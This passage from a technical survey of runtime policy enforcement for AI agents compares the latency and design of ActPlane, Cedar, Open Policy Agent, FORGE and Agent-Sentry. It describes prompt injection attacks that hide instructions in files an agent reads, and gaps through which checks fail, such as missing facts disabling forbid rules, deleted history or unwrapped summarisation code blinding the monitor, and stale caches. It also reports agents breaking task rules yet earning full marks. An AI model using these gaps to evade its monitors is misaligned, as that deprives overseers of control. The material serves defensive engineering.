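3. The labels spread with the data. If the process starts another program or writes a file, the program or file receives the label too.
4. At each monitored operation, the kernel compares the labels with the rules. If a rule keeps secret keys off the network, the kernel refuses the connection.

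ActPlane stores each object's labels in a single 64-bit number, so spreading them takes one quick operation. The kernel can connect a network request to a file the agent read hundreds of actions earlier without rereading the session's history.

An ActPlane rule can block an operation before it happens, kill the offending process afterwards, or just notify the agent. Only blocking is synchronous. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 policies from real software projects into ActPlane's rule language. Of the resulting clauses, 29% blocked an operation and 66% notified the agent, so most would not delay operations.

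In the team's tests with 32 rules loaded, replaying 68 tool actions from an agent took 1.9% longer than without ActPlane, and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. Compilation starts many processes and reads many files, so it triggers more checks in a given time. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

These figures come from three trials per configuration. No rule fired in any trial, so the figures exclude the time needed to stop an action and explain the refusal to the agent. The team's timings of single operations are medians with no p99, so they don't measure stalls.

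The 1.9% is hard to apply to a live agent because the replay's pauses between tool actions were probably much shorter than real ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to these pauses for the model, and elsewhere they put a model turn at 2–10 seconds. If the replay had included pauses of even 2 seconds, 1.9% would be at least 38 ms per action, but they estimate that ActPlane adds no more than about 0.1 ms to all the operations in a tool call. With longer pauses, a live agent would probably have a smaller percentage overhead.

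### Checking a latency claim

PolicyLayer's total p99 of 96 ms is the sum of the p99s of its two steps, 72 ms and 24 ms. PolicyLayer seems to have added the p50s and p95s in the same way, but the percentiles of separate steps can't generally be added to get the percentile of the total. If both p99s are correct, we can conclude only that at least 98% of payments finish both steps within 96 ms. The 24 ms figure also conflicts with PolicyLayer's breakdown of the second step, in which 2% of checks take 30 ms or longer, so the p99 of that step must be at least 30 ms.

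In *AgentWall*, one file read set both the p95 and the maximum, and it was the first test in the series. It took 0.745 ms, while a later file write in the same workspace took 0.139 ms, so the first test may have included one-off start-up work.

Microsoft discarded its first 100 runs to avoid start-up effects, so its results fairly represent an engine that stays running for weeks. But if each 40-action task starts a new process, the engine makes fewer than 100 checks before the task ends, and all of them fall within the period that Microsoft discarded.

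A continuous test loop can also make checks look faster than they are in use. In AI Agent Assembly's tests, the typical round trip rose from about 80 microseconds in a continuous loop to 144 when ten clients together sent 1,000 requests per second. Queueing probably explains little of this, because 1,000 requests of 80 microseconds occupy only 8% of each second. More likely, the continuous loop keeps the processor active and its caches full, while the processor goes idle when clients pause between requests. Agents also pause between requests, so the slower figure is more realistic for them.

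Heavy load has a much larger effect. In the load test from */v1/authorize performance baseline (TASK-1313)*, the gateway had a p99 of 5.4 ms at 150 requests per second. At 1,000 requests per second, the median latency was 5 seconds, the p99 was 29.9 seconds and more than half of the requests failed. The database could save only about 130–150 decisions per second, so requests queued.

Some requests waited for seconds even at low load. In the test at 100 requests per second, the load generator sent 6,000 requests in 60 seconds and all of them succeeded, but it reported a throughput of only 92 per second. It calculates throughput by dividing the number of successful requests by the time until the last reply arrives, so the last reply must have come about 65 seconds after the test began. At least one request therefore took about 5 seconds. The p99 was still only 5.7 ms because it doesn't reflect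 how long the slowest 60 of the 6,000 requests took.

The way a load generator sends requests also affects the result. Suppose a policy service answers in 1 ms but freezes for one second during a ten-second test:

- A client that waits for each reply before sending the next request makes about 9,000 requests, and only one of them is slow. The p99 is 1 ms.
- A generator that sends 100 requests per second on a fixed schedule makes 1,000 requests, and about 100 of them arrive during the freeze. The p99 is about 900 ms.

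Engineers call the first client's error coordinated omission, because the client stops sending requests just when they would have to queue. The gateway's developers avoided it by using a generator with a fixed schedule. Microsoft's benchmark ran one check after another, which is realistic for a single agent that waits for each decision. The benchmark doesn't show what happens when hundreds of agents share an engine and the others keep sending requests while one waits.

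A check may also be fast because it isn't applying the right rules. If a developer installs Microsoft's engine but loads no policy files, the engine allows every action by default, though it denies an action if an error occurs during evaluation. The gateway's developers found a similar problem while timing their rule engine. A bug prevented customers' rules from loading, so the gateway silently used only its standard rules, and the benchmark still met its target of under 1 ms. A latency test should therefore include actions the policy forbids and confirm that the engine denies them.

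### Whether sub-millisecond checks matter

In the worked budget above, someone watching a single agent would hardly notice even 50 ms per check. Microsoft makes a similar argument, comparing its full stack with a model call of 200–2,000 ms and putting the overhead below 0.04%. That percentage uses the median, but even the p99 would add only 0.2% to a 200 ms call. PolicyLayer makes the same argument for a much slower check, which takes 45 ms of a 3.5-second payment.

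Speed matters more when many agents share a service. Suppose 10,000 agents each request an action every 4 seconds, or 2,500 checks per second. At the rates in Microsoft's benchmark, the policy engine alone would use 2.4% of one processor core's time, and the full stack would use 22%. The gateway, limited to about 150 checks per second, could serve only 600 of these agents. A faster policy engine would barely raise that limit, because the delay comes from the database.

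Long chains of actions are a weaker reason to want a sub-millisecond check, because each action adds model time as well as checking time. In a 1,000-action task at 4 seconds per action, the model takes 67 minutes. If every check took 0.42 ms, the full stack's p99, checking would add less than half a second. Chain length matters more if each check slows down as the session grows, or if a slow check can trigger a timeout and block the task.

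Microseconds matter most when a single action triggers a large number of checks. A big software build might open a million files. Zheng and colleagues measured about 6.3 extra microseconds per opening with 32 rules, which would add about 6 seconds if the build opened the files one after another. A 50 ms network check at each opening would add almost 14 hours. Speed also matters when an action doesn't follow a much slower model turn. Robots often need a response within 10 ms, and Microsoft warns that its full stack may be too slow for them.

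None of these projects measured whether people are less likely to bypass a faster check. PolicyLayer says latency is the first thing every chief technology officer asks about, but that is a vendor's account of its sales conversations. Microsoft argues that optional security tends to go unadopted, yet every layer of its toolkit is optional. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that Microsoft's project cites no evidence from production use. *AgentWall* predicts that users will eventually bypass a system that asks them to approve every trivial operation, but a faster policy engine would not change how often the system interrupts them.

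## Cedar and Open Policy Agent: keeping rules in memory and evaluating few of them

Microsoft timed its engine with at most 100 rules. A large company might need thousands to cover all its agents and tools, and most of them would not apply to any given action. General-purpose policy engines stay fast with that many rules by preparing them in advance and evaluating only those that could apply. Two well-known examples are Cedar, an open-source policy language and engine from AWS, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that runs policies written in a language called Rego. Microsoft's toolkit accepts both languages, and Gatekeeper uses OPA to check changes to Kubernetes server clusters.

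### How Cedar decides on a refund

Suppose a shop's support agent has a tool that issues refunds. The two Cedar policies below control the tool. The first resembles an example in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*. That example limits refunds to amounts under 200 and to users with a particular role.

```
permit (principal in Team::"refund-agents",
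        action == Action::"process_refund",
        resource == Shop::"online")
when { context.amount < 200 };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"process_refund",
        resource)
when { context.account_frozen };
```

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context (any other facts the rules need). Here the principal is the agent `support-7`, a member of the refund team, and the resource is the online shop. Cedar decides in three steps:

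1. It compares the request with each policy's scope, the part in round brackets. Both policies match this request.
2. It evaluates the condition after `when`, using the facts in the context.
3. It allows the action if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. Otherwise it denies the action.

| Amount | Account frozen? | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
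| $120 | No | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Allow |
| $120 | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Deny |
| $450 | No | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Deny |
| $120 | Missing from the request | Satisfied | Error | Allow |

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so the $450 refund fails even though no policy forbids it. The last row shows how a missing fact can disable a prohibition, because Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance, but the developer has to supply a schema listing the facts that each request contains, and the requests have to match it.

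Cedar has no general loops, so an evaluation always ends. Most operators take constant time, and policies generally run in time proportional to their size (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The exception is comparing one set with another, which takes quadratic time in the worst case. If an agent supplied 10,000 email recipients and a rule compared them with a list of 10,000 approved addresses, Cedar might need up to 100 million comparisons. Limiting the size of the agent's arguments would prevent this.

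Cedar policies also have no side effects and can't read files or query servers, so evaluating them never involves waiting for either. Other software must check whether the account is frozen, or retrieve the agent's earlier actions for rules that depend on them, and put the results in the context. The time these lookups take doesn't count towards Cedar's evaluation time.

Rego is more flexible than Cedar, but its evaluation time is harder to predict. A Rego policy can search through data during evaluation. It can also call a web service, and the check then takes at least as long as the service takes to respond. Cutler and colleagues say Rego evaluation can take exponential time in the worst case, though they expect typical authorization policies to run much faster. For decisions with a budget of about 1 ms, Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* recommends a restricted "linear fragment"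 of the language, in which the engine goes through each rule's conditions without searching, so evaluation time grows at most linearly with the size of the policy.

### Work done before the request arrives

By default, OPA holds all its rules and reference data in memory, so a check doesn't wait for a disk or database. According to OPA's documentation, 10,000 simple access rules take up about 130 MB of memory, and JSON data takes up about 20 times as much space in memory as on disk. If 100 agents on one machine each ran their own engine with those 10,000 rules, the rules alone would need 13 GB. The agents could share one engine instead, but each check would then have to travel between processes, which took a median of 0.144 ms in AI Agent Assembly's tests.

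**Parsing and compiling at load.** An engine has to parse and compile a policy before it can evaluate it. In a sample run from OPA's documentation, this preparation took almost 3 ms for a small policy that looks up users' roles, and evaluation took 0.44 ms. When OPA prepared the same policy once and evaluated it 27,295 times, the median was 0.036 ms and the p99 was 0.134 ms. If every check starts a new process, as the hook in Zhou's tests did, the engine has to prepare the policy again each time.

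OPA can also convert its reference data when it loads the data instead of at each check. This speeds up reading but uses more memory and slows startup and updates.

**Partial evaluation** works out in advance the parts of a decision that don't depend on the request. Suppose a Rego policy allows an action if any of the agent's roles includes permission for it. The table of roles is already known, so OPA can search it when the operator builds the policy and replace the search with direct conditions, such as "the agent is `support-7` and the action is `process_refund`". The resulting policy can run in linear time.

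OPA leaves partial evaluation off by default, and its documentation recommends the first of two optimization levels. Partial evaluation can't help with conditions that depend wholly on the request, such as the refund's amount. When an operator builds a bundle, a package of rules and data, OPA also treats data from outside the bundle as unknown. If someone's role changes, the operator must rebuild the policy, and until then the engine applies the old role.

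### Finding 12 rules among 10,000

The techniques above make each rule faster to evaluate. An index reduces the number of rules to evaluate, which matters more when there are thousands of them. Cutler and colleagues call this slicing. Their scheme files each Cedar policy under a key made of the principal and the resource named in its scope, with "any" in place of either one that the scope doesn't name.

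Suppose a company has 10,000 policies, and `support-7` requests a refund. The agent belongs to one team, and the online shop belongs to one group of shops. A relevant policy must name the agent, its team or any principal, and it must name the shop, its group or any resource. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 possible keys. Cedar looks up all nine and finds, say, 12 policies. If a lookup takes 0.1 microseconds and a policy takes 0.5 to evaluate, the times are:

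| Method | Lookups | Policies evaluated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate everything | 0 | 10,000 | 5 ms |
| Look up the keys first | 9 | 12 | 0.007 ms |

The index can't change the decision. Cutler and colleagues used a program that checks mathematical proofs to prove that the request can never satisfy a policy outside the slice.

The scheme works badly if the agent and the resource belong to many groups. With 50 groups each, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 keys to look up. It also doesn't help with policies that name neither a principal nor a resource, because Cedar has to evaluate them for every request. The forbid policy above is one of these. It names an action, but the published scheme doesn't use actions, so Cedar would evaluate the policy even for a request to read a calendar. If 2,000 of the 10,000 policies were like this, each check would take at least 1 ms. Classmethod's refund policy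 covers all authenticated users and tests the role in its conditions, so the principal wouldn't narrow the search for that policy either.

Cutler and colleagues tested slicing on two applications in which they wrote a separate rule for each permission. Slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. They also wrote a version of each application with a few general rules that look up permissions in the data. Compared with those versions, the sliced rules had a median decision time about 18% lower in one application and 94% higher in the other. A team that can express its policy in a few general rules may therefore not need an index.

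OPA indexes rules by the conditions inside them, but only if those conditions are simple. It can index a test such as `input.tool == "process_refund"`, but not one that goes through a list, such as whether any recipient equals a given address. Nor can it index file patterns that contain `**`, which match everything below a directory at any depth. Coding agents often need rules about whole directories, and OPA would have to evaluate those rules for more requests.

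The layout of the reference data matters for the same reason. OPA has to search a list to find the right user, but it can go straight to the entry in a table keyed by user. Capital One's *Optimizing OPA performance* reports that switching from a list to a table alone made policies run 99% faster. *From maps to bitmaps (and from bitmaps to bitmaps)*, by Cerbos, which makes a competing engine, also treats much of the speed problem as one of indexing. The company rewrote its index twice in about three months to keep typical round trips on one network below a millisecond.

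**Early exit** saves time after the index has selected which rules to evaluate. If several Rego rules can each produce "allow", OPA stops as soon as one does. It can't stop early if the selected rules can produce different answers, because a later rule might conflict with the first. Early exit also doesn't help when no rule matches, since OPA has to try every selected rule before it can deny the action. Cedar benefits less from early exit, because a forbid policy can override a permit policy that has already been satisfied. The algorithm Cutler and colleagues published evaluates every policy in the slice, which takes little time if there are only 12.

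**Cached decisions** avoid evaluation. A cache saves only microseconds when the engine is local, but it can save tens of milliseconds when the engine is across a network. The cache must distinguish requests by every fact that could affect the answer. If it stored a refund decision under only the agent and the tool, approval of a $20 refund would also cover one for $2,000. But if it also includes the amount, the customer and the session context, few requests will be identical and the cache will rarely help. AWS's *Migrating from Open Policy Agent to Amazon Verified Permissions* tells developers to consider time as well. If a policy allows an action only until 5 p.m., a decision cached at 4:59 could let it run after hours.

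### AWS's benchmark and the replies to it

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source engine that decides access from relationships, such as who owns a folder. All 15 authors did the work at AWS, which develops Cedar. They tested three sample applications, one modelled on Google Drive, one modelled on GitHub and a small to-do list. For each application and data size, they generated 200 random datasets and 500 requests per dataset, or 100,000 requests. They confirmed that the three engines gave the same answers.

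The timings cover only the decision itself, with all rules and data in memory. They exclude parsing the policies, loading the data and handling web requests. Averaged over the data sizes, Cedar's median was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA's and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's. The results for the Google Drive example show how much the gap depends on the amount of data:

| Engine | p50, 5 of each item | p50, 50 of each item | p99, 5 of each item | p99, 50 of each item |
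|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.004 ms | 0.005 ms | Below 0.01 ms | Below 0.01 ms |
| OpenFGA | 0.089 ms | 0.219 ms | 0.283 ms | 3.012 ms |
| Rego | 0.076 ms | 0.676 ms | 0.391 ms | 1.933 ms |

The items are users, groups, documents and folders. All three applications involve chains of membership, such as a user in a group that belongs to another group. Cedar and OpenFGA handle these chains natively, while the Rego policies had to trace them at each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the chains beforehand, but they object that this moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy. They note that OpenFGA's developers intended its in-memory store mainly for debugging and hadn't optimized it. The refund policy needs only one membership test, so the benchmark probably overstates the advantage Cedar would have for that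 policy.

This gap is negligible for a single agent but matters on a shared service. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example generate 2,500 checks per second. At its highest median in the table, Rego would need about 1.7 processor cores for that load, while Cedar would need about 1% of one core.

AWS recommends moving from OPA to Amazon Verified Permissions, its hosted service for Cedar policies, citing the comparison in which Cedar was 42–60 times faster than Rego. But many OPA users run the engine next to their application, so moving to a hosted service would add a network request. In the Google Drive example, the move would speed up checks only if that request added less than 0.67 ms.

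Styra, the company that created Rego, argues in *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* that Cedar can express too little, though it doesn't dispute the timings. Cedar can't loop through a list of arbitrary items, define helper functions or return anything except permit or forbid. This would restrict an operator who wants to block emails to outside addresses, because Cedar can test whether all the recipients are on an approved list but can't check how each address ends. Another program would have to do that first and pass Cedar the result, and its running time counts toward the latency budget.

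Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes more recent tests, which the security firm Doyensec built with funding from Teleport, a maker of access-control software. Rego failed tests that used requests designed to overload the engine, and Cedar passed them. Rego, OpenFGA and Teleport's own engine also failed a test with a limit of 0.05 on the time to evaluate regular expressions (patterns for matching text). The test didn't apply to Cedar, whose designers left regular expressions out for safety.

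Teleport advises against using the results to compare engines, because nobody tuned the engines for the tests. Another reason for caution is that Rego failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets of data but passed the same test with 10,000 and 100,000. Teleport also expects Cedar to fail a test of whether prohibitions still hold after an error (the weakness in the last row of the refund table), but this is a prediction, not a measured result.

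A newer study, *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026), measures Cedar as part of a working system by connecting two databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL, to a separate Cedar server. On a standard test of business transactions, throughput fell by less than 3.9% for MySQL and 1.3% for PostgreSQL. The overhead is low partly because the database queries Cedar only when its own permissions would refuse the request. A Cedar prohibition therefore can't block anything the database already allows, so the design would suit an agent only if its database account started with very few permissions.

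### The price of local copies

An engine with its own copy of the rules doesn't have to wait for a central server, but the copy can be out of date. In a typical OPA setup, each engine downloads policy bundles from central storage. Suppose an operator removes the agent `support-7` from the refund team at noon, and the engines download updates once a minute. At one action every four seconds, the agent could take up to 15 more actions under its old permissions. If the application also caches decisions for five minutes, it could store an "allow" just before the update arrives and keep using it until almost six minutes after the removal, which is enough time for up to 90 actions.

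Styra acknowledges that running a copy of the engine beside each application gives up strong consistency in return for speed and availability. It contrasts this with Zanzibar, Google's internal permission system, which keeps permissions consistent around the world but needs an elaborate distributed cache to do so.

Out-of-date data can cause two kinds of error. If the engine's local copy doesn't yet show that an agent joined the refund team, the engine denies a legitimate refund, and someone will probably complain. The engine also allows refunds it should block when the copy doesn't show that a customer's account is frozen, and people are less likely to notice this error. Shorter update intervals reduce both errors. An operator could also look up the current permissions for refunds and other risky actions and rely on the local copy for the rest, so that the network delay affects only a few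 of the agent's actions.

Rules and data can also end up at different versions if they arrive separately. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) notes that a signature on an OPA bundle protects the files it covers from tampering, but a system using several bundles has to ensure for itself that they belong to the same version. For example, a new rule forbidding refunds to accounts on a fraud list might reach the engine before the list does.

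### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS applies Cedar to AI agents in AgentCore, its platform for running them. It released the policy feature as a preview in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), operators write rules in Cedar, or in ordinary language that the service converts to Cedar, and attach them to a gateway that evaluates each tool request before allowing or denying it. The check runs outside the agent's code, so a mistake in that code can't disable it. It covers every action that passes through the gateway, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. As with other gateways, local shell commands don't pass through it.

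AWS's claims about speed are vague. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) promises checks on every tool call "without slowing down" but gives no figure. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a copy of an AWS post on a Hong Kong university website, calls Cedar's evaluation latency "minimal" and attributes this to the language's lack of loops. The benchmark by Cutler and colleagues makes minimal latency plausible for the evaluation itself, but an agent also has to wait for its request to reach the gateway.

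How much latency the feature adds depends on whether the agents already used the gateway to reach their tools. If they did, the policy adds little more than the evaluation time. If the operator moves local tools behind the gateway to check them, each action also needs a network trip, which would take far longer than the Cedar decision.

Operators can also add slower checks at the same gateway. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another copy of an AWS post, describes interceptors, which are customer code that runs before or after a tool call. An interceptor can contain loops and query other services, so Cedar's limits on running time don't apply to it. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AWS added support for Bedrock Guardrails, its service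 for filtering harmful or sensitive content.

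## FORGE: checks that depend on what the agent has already done

Cedar and OPA keep no record of an agent's earlier actions, so on their own they can't enforce a rule like AARM's example, which blocks outside email once the agent has read customer records.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research system for enforcing rules that depend on what the agent has already done. With 32 agents running at once, its median decision took 0.19 ms, although the sessions were short.

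### Why history makes checks slower

An engine that rereads the agent's whole record at every check does far more work in long sessions, as the AARM illustration showed. Check number *k* reads *k* entries, so *n* checks read

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

entries in total, which grows roughly with *n*².

The email rule needs only one flag, which the system sets when the agent reads customer records. Engineers call this an incremental method because the system updates a small amount of stored state after each event instead of recomputing it from the history.

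Other rules need more state than one flag:

| Rule | What the system has to keep |
|---|---|
| No outside email after reading customer records | One flag |
| No more than 20 refunds in any hour | The times of the last 20 refunds |
| No publishing code until a security scan has passed on every edit | The edits that no passing scan has covered |
| No outside email influenced by customer records, even through another agent | Labels that travel with messages, or a graph of what influenced what |

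The rule language also limits which of these checks developers can express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that past-time temporal logic can state conditions on the order of earlier events but can't calculate a rate over a rolling window. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a richer logic that includes time limits, along with an existing program to check it, so developers don't have to write separate code for every such rule.

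### The email rule in FORGE

FORGE keeps a graph of events, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Operators write rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. The email rule, adapted from an example by Palumbo and colleagues, looks like this:

```
HasSecret(e) :- CustomerData(e).
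HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e2), HasSecret(e2).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Datalog evaluation always ends, and its running time is at most polynomial in the amount of data. As sasylabs' *Securing AI agents* points out, operators can also analyse the rules before using them, for instance to find conflicts or compare two versions.

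Suppose a support agent queries the customer database and then tries to email a summary to an outside address:

1. FORGE records the database's reply as an event. The operator has classified that database as customer data.
2. The model receives the reply and requests the email. FORGE adds the request to the graph, with an edge from every message in the model's input.
3. Code that FORGE has wrapped around the agent's tool calls holds the email and sends the request to the reference monitor, the component that returns the decision.
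4. The monitor's policy engine applies the rules. The reply has the secret label, the email depends on the reply, and the email is going outside, so the engine derives `Deny`.
5. The monitor blocks the email and tells the agent why. The agent can then try something else, such as sending the summary to a colleague.

The rule still works if the model paraphrases the records, because the edges depend on what the model received and not on matching text. It also works if one agent reads the records and passes a summary to a second agent, which sends the email. A separate flag for each agent would miss this second case.

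The graph also distinguishes influence from order in time. If an agent requests the database query and the email in the same turn, the email can't contain the query's result, even if the database replies first. FORGE draws no edge between the two and allows the email, whereas a rule based on log order might block it.

However, this graph is no more precise than the flag for a single agent that sends its whole conversation to the model at every step. Every later action depends on everything in the conversation, so once the agent reads a customer record, it cannot send outside email until the conversation ends.

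A more detailed rule can check where each argument came from. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads. All three agents below also received repeated reminders of the user's task:

| Enforcement | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not attacked | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
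| Block consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |
| Check the origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |

Checking arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks while giving about the same protection, but the agent still failed a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. AgentDojo is a weak test of rules about the order of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that general rules of this kind did no better than a keyword list on existing benchmarks, which mostly lack approvals and timestamps.

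### What FORGE updates and what it recomputes

As a session proceeds, FORGE adds new events and edges to its graph and sends only these changes to the policy engine, which keeps the graph in memory. But the engine doesn't evaluate policies incrementally, and Palumbo and colleagues list this as future work.

An earlier version of the system, called PCAS, used an incremental Datalog engine. The current version's engine is derived from Soufflé, a fast conventional Datalog engine. An incremental engine does extra bookkeeping, so recomputing from scratch can be faster in a short session. The incremental engine should eventually be faster as the session grows, but Palumbo and colleagues don't report how long the session must be.

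The way FORGE draws edges could make long sessions expensive. Suppose each action adds two messages to the conversation, the model's request and the tool's result, and the model receives the whole conversation each time. Request number *k* then gets about 2*k* edges, and the graph has about *n*(*n* + 1) edges after *n* actions. If every check went through every edge, the work would grow with *n*³:

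| Actions in the session | Edges in the graph | Edges read over all checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 440 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 343,400 |
| 1,000 | about 1 million | about 334 million |

This is a calculation from the design, not a measurement. A good engine could skip edges that don't matter to the decision and save its earlier conclusions. An event's past never changes, so once the engine has worked out that a message carries customer data, it can store that label. To check a new request, it would then need only the labels of the messages in the model's input. If it also kept one combined label for the whole conversation, that label would work like the single flag, and each check would take constant time.

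### Task success with and without enforcement

The main evaluation used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following an airline's or a shop's policy. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted all 164 tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. Both groups had the policy in their prompts. The table groups each pairing of a task with a model by whether FORGE denied any action in its four enforced runs:

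| Group | Pairings | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, some action denied | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, nothing denied | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Shop, some action denied | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Shop, nothing denied | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The success rate, weighted by group size, rose from about 75% to 81% on the airline tasks and from 86% to 87% on the shop tasks. The gains came where FORGE intervened, probably because the agent learns from a denial which step it has missed. FORGE denied at least one call in 199 of the 1,968 enforced runs, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those 199.

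An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger gain, from 58% to 98%, on six selected tasks. The full benchmark is a better guide to what an operator could expect.

Task success also understates how often agents break the rules. In 17 of the shop runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before confirming the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks. The benchmark mostly scores the final state of the database, which doesn't show the order of the agent's actions.

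### Server latency and client latency

Palumbo and colleagues timed checks while GPT-5.2 worked on eight of the airline tasks, with between 1 and 32 sessions running at once. With 32 sessions, the median check took 0.19 ms measured at the server and 0.72 ms measured at the client. The server figure covers processing at the reference monitor. The client figure also includes running the wrapper code around the tool call, sending the request and reply, and handling the response.

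An agent waits for the client figure. The gap of about 0.5 ms suggests that nearly three-quarters of the typical wait comes from outside the monitor, so even an infinitely fast policy engine would save only about a quarter of it. (Subtracting two medians gives only an approximate breakdown.)

The paper plots the p99 on a graph but doesn't state its value in the text. The two medians aren't enough to tell whether FORGE would meet a budget set at the p99.

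Thirty-two agents are also a light load. If each acts once every four seconds, they make eight checks per second, which at 0.19 ms each would occupy one worker in the policy engine for about 0.15% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues ran a heavier test by repeatedly replaying 998 recorded checks. The graph stayed fixed during the replay, so the test left out the time needed to update it.

Those 998 checks came from 128 sessions, or about eight per session. The timings are therefore weak evidence about sessions with hundreds of actions, where an engine that recomputes its conclusions is most likely to slow down.

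FORGE rules can also call outside code. In one deployment, a rule calls a language model to check whether a reply reveals why someone is unavailable for a meeting. Such a check takes at least as long as the model call, so the sub-millisecond median doesn't apply to it.

Denials can add far more time than checks. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug side effects and need approval before querying a US government database. FORGE blocked 40 premature queries in 15 runs, and the mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. That is about 3 seconds per blocked query, or the time taken by about 4,000 checks at the client median. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra steps the agents took to get approval and try again.

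### Memory, synchronisation and shortened histories

Palumbo and colleagues give no figures for memory. As a rough estimate, if each edge takes 16 bytes, the million edges in the 1,000-action session above would need 16 MB. Each worker in the policy engine holds its own copy of the graph, so the edges for 100 such sessions on eight workers would need almost 13 GB, not counting the text of the messages.

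Separate copies also have to stay up to date. FORGE numbers each update to the graph, and every check carries the number of the update that completes the action's history. A worker waits to decide until its copy has reached that number. If the update recording the database's reply is late, the check on the outside email is therefore delayed, but the email can't get through because of the missing update.

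This protection can fail when a wrapped function starts several tasks at once and those tasks send messages through code that FORGE hasn't wrapped. The engine may then base its decision on an incomplete graph.

Simultaneous actions raise a different problem. If a rule allows one refund per order and two agents request a refund for the same order at the same moment, neither request depends on the other, so both could pass before either refund appears in the graph. PolicyLayer's payment service guards against this by reserving the amount during the check.

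Deleting old events can limit both memory and checking time, but it can also disable the email rule, as AARM's window of recent actions can. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a policy is "blind" to an influence if the edges that would have recorded it are missing.

It is safer to work out the labels before deleting any events and keep them on the events that remain. If the operator later adds a rule about, say, medical data, the system still can't label the events it has deleted. Rules that add things up also need a running total. For example, one FORGE policy for coding agents blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines have gone unscanned, and counting only recent actions would leave out the oldest unscanned lines.

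Some agents also replace a long conversation with a summary so that it fits in the model's input. If FORGE wraps the model call that writes the summary, the summary depends on the old messages, and so does every action that follows from it. The graph also grows more slowly, because later requests have fewer messages in their input. But if the agent's software makes the summary in code that FORGE doesn't cover, the chain of edges breaks, so the engine allows the email.

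## Agent-Sentry and NOMOS: keeping language models out of most checks

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the bill in `bills.txt`, and the file gives an account number the agent has never paid. FORGE could establish that the number came from the file, but not whether an attacker had changed the number. A model judge can read the file and often tell, but it is slow. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured average of 1.2 s per call for its judge, or 48 s over the 40 actions in the worked budget.

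Agent-Sentry scores every action with a fast program and calls a language model judge only when the score is inconclusive. NOMOS, a compiler for written policies, uses a language model only in advance, to turn the policy into rules, so its checks never have to wait for a model.

### Scoring an action by the origin of its arguments

Agent-Sentry defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The attacker can word those instructions in any way, but at least one argument in the resulting action, such as an account number, must come from an untrusted source. The fast part of the check therefore examines each argument's provenance, or origin, and ignores the wording.

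Agent-Sentry adds fields to every tool's arguments, where the agent's own model records the source of each value and whether it copied, derived or generated it. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. An attacker who manipulates the model could also make it record a false source, so Agent-Sentry searches the untrusted text for the value.

A program then computes 17 features of the action, in four groups. If the payment in the example has two arguments, the account and the amount, typical features are:

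| Group | Example of a feature | Value for the bill payment |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Number of earlier calls that retrieved data | 1 |
| Data flow | Share of arguments from untrusted sources | 100% |
| Information flow | Sensitive arguments missing from the user's request | 2 |
| Value tracing | Arguments that appear word for word in untrusted text | 2 |

XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, combines 100 small decision trees to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. The bill payment would probably fall in between, because its features would be the same if an attacker had changed the account number.

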